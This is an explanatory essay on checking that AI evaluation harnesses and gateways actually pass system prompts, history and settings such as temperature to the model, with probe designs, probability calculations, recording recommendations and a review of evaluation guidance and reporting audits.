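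The policy still leaves gaps for a tester. The gateway reports dropped fields but not changed values. Recent Claude models have no "minimal" effort level, so the gateway sends "low" instead, and strict mode allows this because it counts as mapping. For OpenAI, Azure and servers that copy OpenAI's format, the gateway forwards the request almost unchanged, and if such a server accepts a temperature but ignores it, the gateway doesn't report it. On the route for OpenAI's Codex models, the list of dropped fields appears in the header and the trace but not in the body, so a harness that reads only the body would miss them.

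Whether to drop an unsupported setting or refuse the request also depends on the user's purpose. Dropping the random seed hardly matters to a customer-support product, but it prevents a tester from repeating a run exactly. Testers should therefore start in strict mode, see what fails, and then decide which settings can be dropped.

### Probes before the run

A probe is a harmless request whose answer shows whether some part of the interface works, but any probe can pass while something is still wrong.

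| Probe | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt asks for a code word at the end of every reply | The text reached the model | The adapter may have put it in the user's message |
| The system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions about format | With a control, that the system role affects the model | Safety instructions may have a different priority |
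| The user states a fact in the first turn and asks for it in the third | The first turn reached the model | The adapter may have flattened the history |
| A scripted assistant turn states a fact, and the user asks for it | The invented turn reached the model | The model may have read it as a quotation |
| A new session asks for a fact from the previous one, and the system doesn't know it | That fact did not carry over | Other information may have |
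| The harness repeats one question at temperature 0 and gets identical answers | The replies vary little | Other temperatures may not work |

An instruction with a visible effect makes a better first probe than a secret that the user asks the model to reveal. Some models avoid disclosing their system prompts, and a refusal would look like a missing prompt.

The conflict probe needs a control. If the system prompt asks for lower case, the user asks for capitals, and the model follows the user, the adapter may have merged the two messages, or the model may give system instructions little weight, as Llama-3.1-8B did. The tester should add the control that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used, which puts both instructions in the user's message, and compare how often the model follows the lower-case instruction in each condition. With 100 conflicts per condition, chance would rarely produce a gap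 of more than 14 percentage points. A larger gap in either direction is evidence that the system role reached the model.

If there is no gap, the probe can't show whether the prompt was merged or the model ignores the role. For an open model on their own server, testers can find out by printing the string that the chat template produces. For a closed model, they may not be able to find out.

The memory probe has a similar limit, because a flattened history still contains the fact and the model can answer correctly from it. The native request shows whether the harness sent one message or several, but not whether the provider combined them later. The scripted version of the probe fails when a server session ignores invented turns, a problem the ordinary version would not detect.

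### Checking a temperature of 0

To find out whether a system applies a temperature of 0, a tester can look for a question that it answers one way half the time and another way the other half at its default setting. The tester then requests a temperature of 0 and repeats the question ten times. If the system ignores the setting, the chance that all ten answers match is

2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%.

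Ten identical answers are therefore good evidence that something has removed the randomness. For a question that gets the more common answer with probability p, the chance of n identical answers is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probe becomes much weaker as the question becomes more one-sided.

| Split at the default setting | Ten identical answers by chance | 22 identical answers by chance |
|---|---|---|
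| 50/50 | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 75/25 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 90/10 | 35% | 10% |

Mixed answers are harder to interpret because batching can change replies even at temperature 0, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns in its guidance. Replies to an evenly split question are especially likely to change, since the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. A system that applies the setting correctly may therefore still give both answers.

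A 75/25 question is safer, but it needs 22 repetitions instead of ten for the same level of confidence. At a default temperature of 1, its leading token is ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1, which is normally far too much for a rounding error to reverse. This reasoning assumes that one token decides the answer. A model that reasons first can take a different path after an early rounding difference, so mixed answers from a reasoning model are weaker evidence.

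Identical answers can also mislead. A cache like promptfoo's may return the first answer ten times, so the tester has to turn it off. A probe at temperature 0 also doesn't test other values. DeepSeek's old conversion would have passed because it left 0 unchanged, even though it turned 1 into 0.3.

The same question can test an intermediate temperature. If its replies split 75/25 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, so the replies should split 90/10 at 0.5. If 100 replies at 0.5 still split about 75/25, the setting probably had no effect.

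### Comparing a trial run with published scores

The International Network's guidance recommends starting with small runs and checking that the results roughly match the developer's published scores, though it doesn't describe probes like those above. Comparing the scores could reveal several faults at once, including a wrong chat template, a compressed model or a provider's configuration change.

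Under the guidance, evaluators should make the comparison on an exploratory set of, for example, two to five items, but that is too few for the purpose. On the mathematics problems where Azure scored 80 percent instead of 93.3, a host with the fault would still get all five of five typical problems right about 33 percent of the time, and a working host would do so about 71 percent of the time. A tester would need a few hundred replies to detect a gap of that size reliably. Safety testers may also have no published score to compare with, because many safety tests are new or private.

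Probes and trial runs show how a system behaves only at the time they are run. Repeating the probes after the main run takes little effort and can catch a change that happened in between.

### What to record

ModelGauge keeps each native request and response and displays them when an error occurs, which helps with debugging. But the mismatches most likely to mislead a tester cause no error, so a harness also needs to save the native request and response when a request succeeds. If a gateway rewrites the request after the harness sends it, the harness should also save whatever the gateway reports about its changes.

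The table shows what a useful record might contain for a run of 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Native requests and responses | Saved for all 1,000 prompts |
| Requested settings | Temperature 0, high effort |
| Effective settings | Temperature unknown (provider's default), effort sent as "high" |
| Warnings | Adapter removed the temperature from 1,000 requests |
| Access path | Harness version, gateway, host, API version, account type and dates |
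| Model that answered | Requested model 930, fallback model 40 |
| Non-answers | 18 blocked by a filter, 9 empty at the token limit, 3 errors |

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry for an effective setting. Copying the requested value would be worse, because readers would assume the run used it.

Testers can't always publish full logs, because replies to harmful prompts may contain dangerous information and published prompts can end up in training data. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives the training-data risk as a reason for keeping the official prompts private. Companies receive only a grade report, with no log of individual items. Settings, warnings and counts of non-answers carry much less risk, so testers can usually print them beside the score and keep the full logs for auditors.

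### What current guidance asks for

NIST took comments on its draft guidance, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to document their settings, track results, look for bugs, and consider reporting results for individual items. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

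The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make transcripts a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents. In their tests of a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which was not visible in the accuracy scores. A transcript can still miss an interface mismatch if it contains only messages in the harness's common format, because it would show a system prompt in its proper place even if the adapter had merged it.

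Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should keep the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and the judge. They should also record the model version, provider, code version and all settings.

The EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration on AI evaluation, offers a more formal standard. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public database for results, with software that converts logs from HELM, Inspect and a third harness. The format marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults.

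| Item | International Network guidance | *Every Eval Ever* |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and responses | Full inputs and outputs | Prompts and outputs, in an optional file |
| Settings | All relevant settings | Temperature, token limit and others, with gaps marked |
| Access path | Provider and known serving details | Hosting platform or local software |
| Model that answered | Model version | One model per record |
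| Non-answers | Categories of failure, found by reading transcripts | Stop reason for each item, if the log has one |

Neither clearly distinguishes requested settings from effective ones. If the adapter drops the requested temperature but the Inspect log still contains it, a converter that copies the logged value will also copy the error into the database. The format's Inspect converter also builds the input text for each item from the user's messages, so the system prompt has to be recorded elsewhere.

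The "one model per record" rule is a problem for fallbacks and routers. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer asked how to submit results from a system with a router. The reply was that a later, more modular version would support several models.

MLCommons has the strictest definition of what a score applies to. For AILuminate, a system under test is one fixed configuration of everything between the prompt and the response, including the temperature and the system prompt. Any change that affects how the response is produced creates a different system, so a model that runs at temperature 0 through one gateway and at 1 through another is two systems, and one score can't cover both.

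The publication rules are much looser. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that announces a grade to give the system's name, the benchmark's name, version and language, and the date it retrieved the result. The company doesn't have to state the temperature or the system prompt. Results count as compatible if they come from the same benchmark version and language. MLCommons also tests systems from the outside, so it can't check directly that a provider kept the configuration fixed.

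Counts of non-answers would be especially useful here because a few replies can decide whether a system gets the top grade. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1 percent violating responses, which means at most 11 out of 12,000 prompts. Suppose a system would give 24 violating replies, but 13 of them come back empty because they reach the token limit. If the evaluator counts empty replies as non-violating, the system gets the top grade with 11 violations.

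OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends that testers who claim a controlled comparison keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. If each system ran under its own optimised setup, testers should label the result as a comparison between whole systems. The label wouldn't reveal a dropped field, but it would help readers judge how much of the difference to credit to the model.

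### How often published results include the settings

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and looked for the minimum information needed to repeat each test. For ordinary tests this was only the temperature and token limit. Agent tests also needed details such as the agent's plan and limits.

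| Missing information | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one required item | 96.5% |
| Token limit | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits, for agent tests | 100% |

In the 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

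These figures describe what reached a database, which may be less than what the testers published. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and papers, and an automatic converter could easily miss a temperature mentioned in an appendix. A few large sources may also dominate the total. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight, the temperature was present in 23 percent of entries, which is still low but much higher than 6 percent. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from the *Every Eval Ever* database.

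The access path is missing even more often. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of entries either omitted the hosting platform or listed it as unknown. Readers of those entries can't tell whether a model ran on its developer's own service, another company's servers or the tester's machine. Even when an entry names a platform, that platform may be a gateway such as OpenRouter, which leaves the actual host unidentified.

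Outside checks are also rare. In the data that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

The audit also can't show how often the reported settings took effect. An entry that lists a temperature of 0 and a token limit counts as complete for an ordinary test, even if the provider ignored the temperature. The share of results with known effective settings could therefore be lower than the 3.5 percent that passed.

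Item-level logs can expose problems that a complete list of settings would miss. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the replies one by one with HELM's published records. On one reasoning test, the published replies from Pythia, a family of open models, were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored low but above zero. They attribute the empty replies to the way the model was served, but caution that without serving details, a log can reveal a discrepancy without identifying its cause. On another test, the two runs had used different examples despite having the same settings, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.
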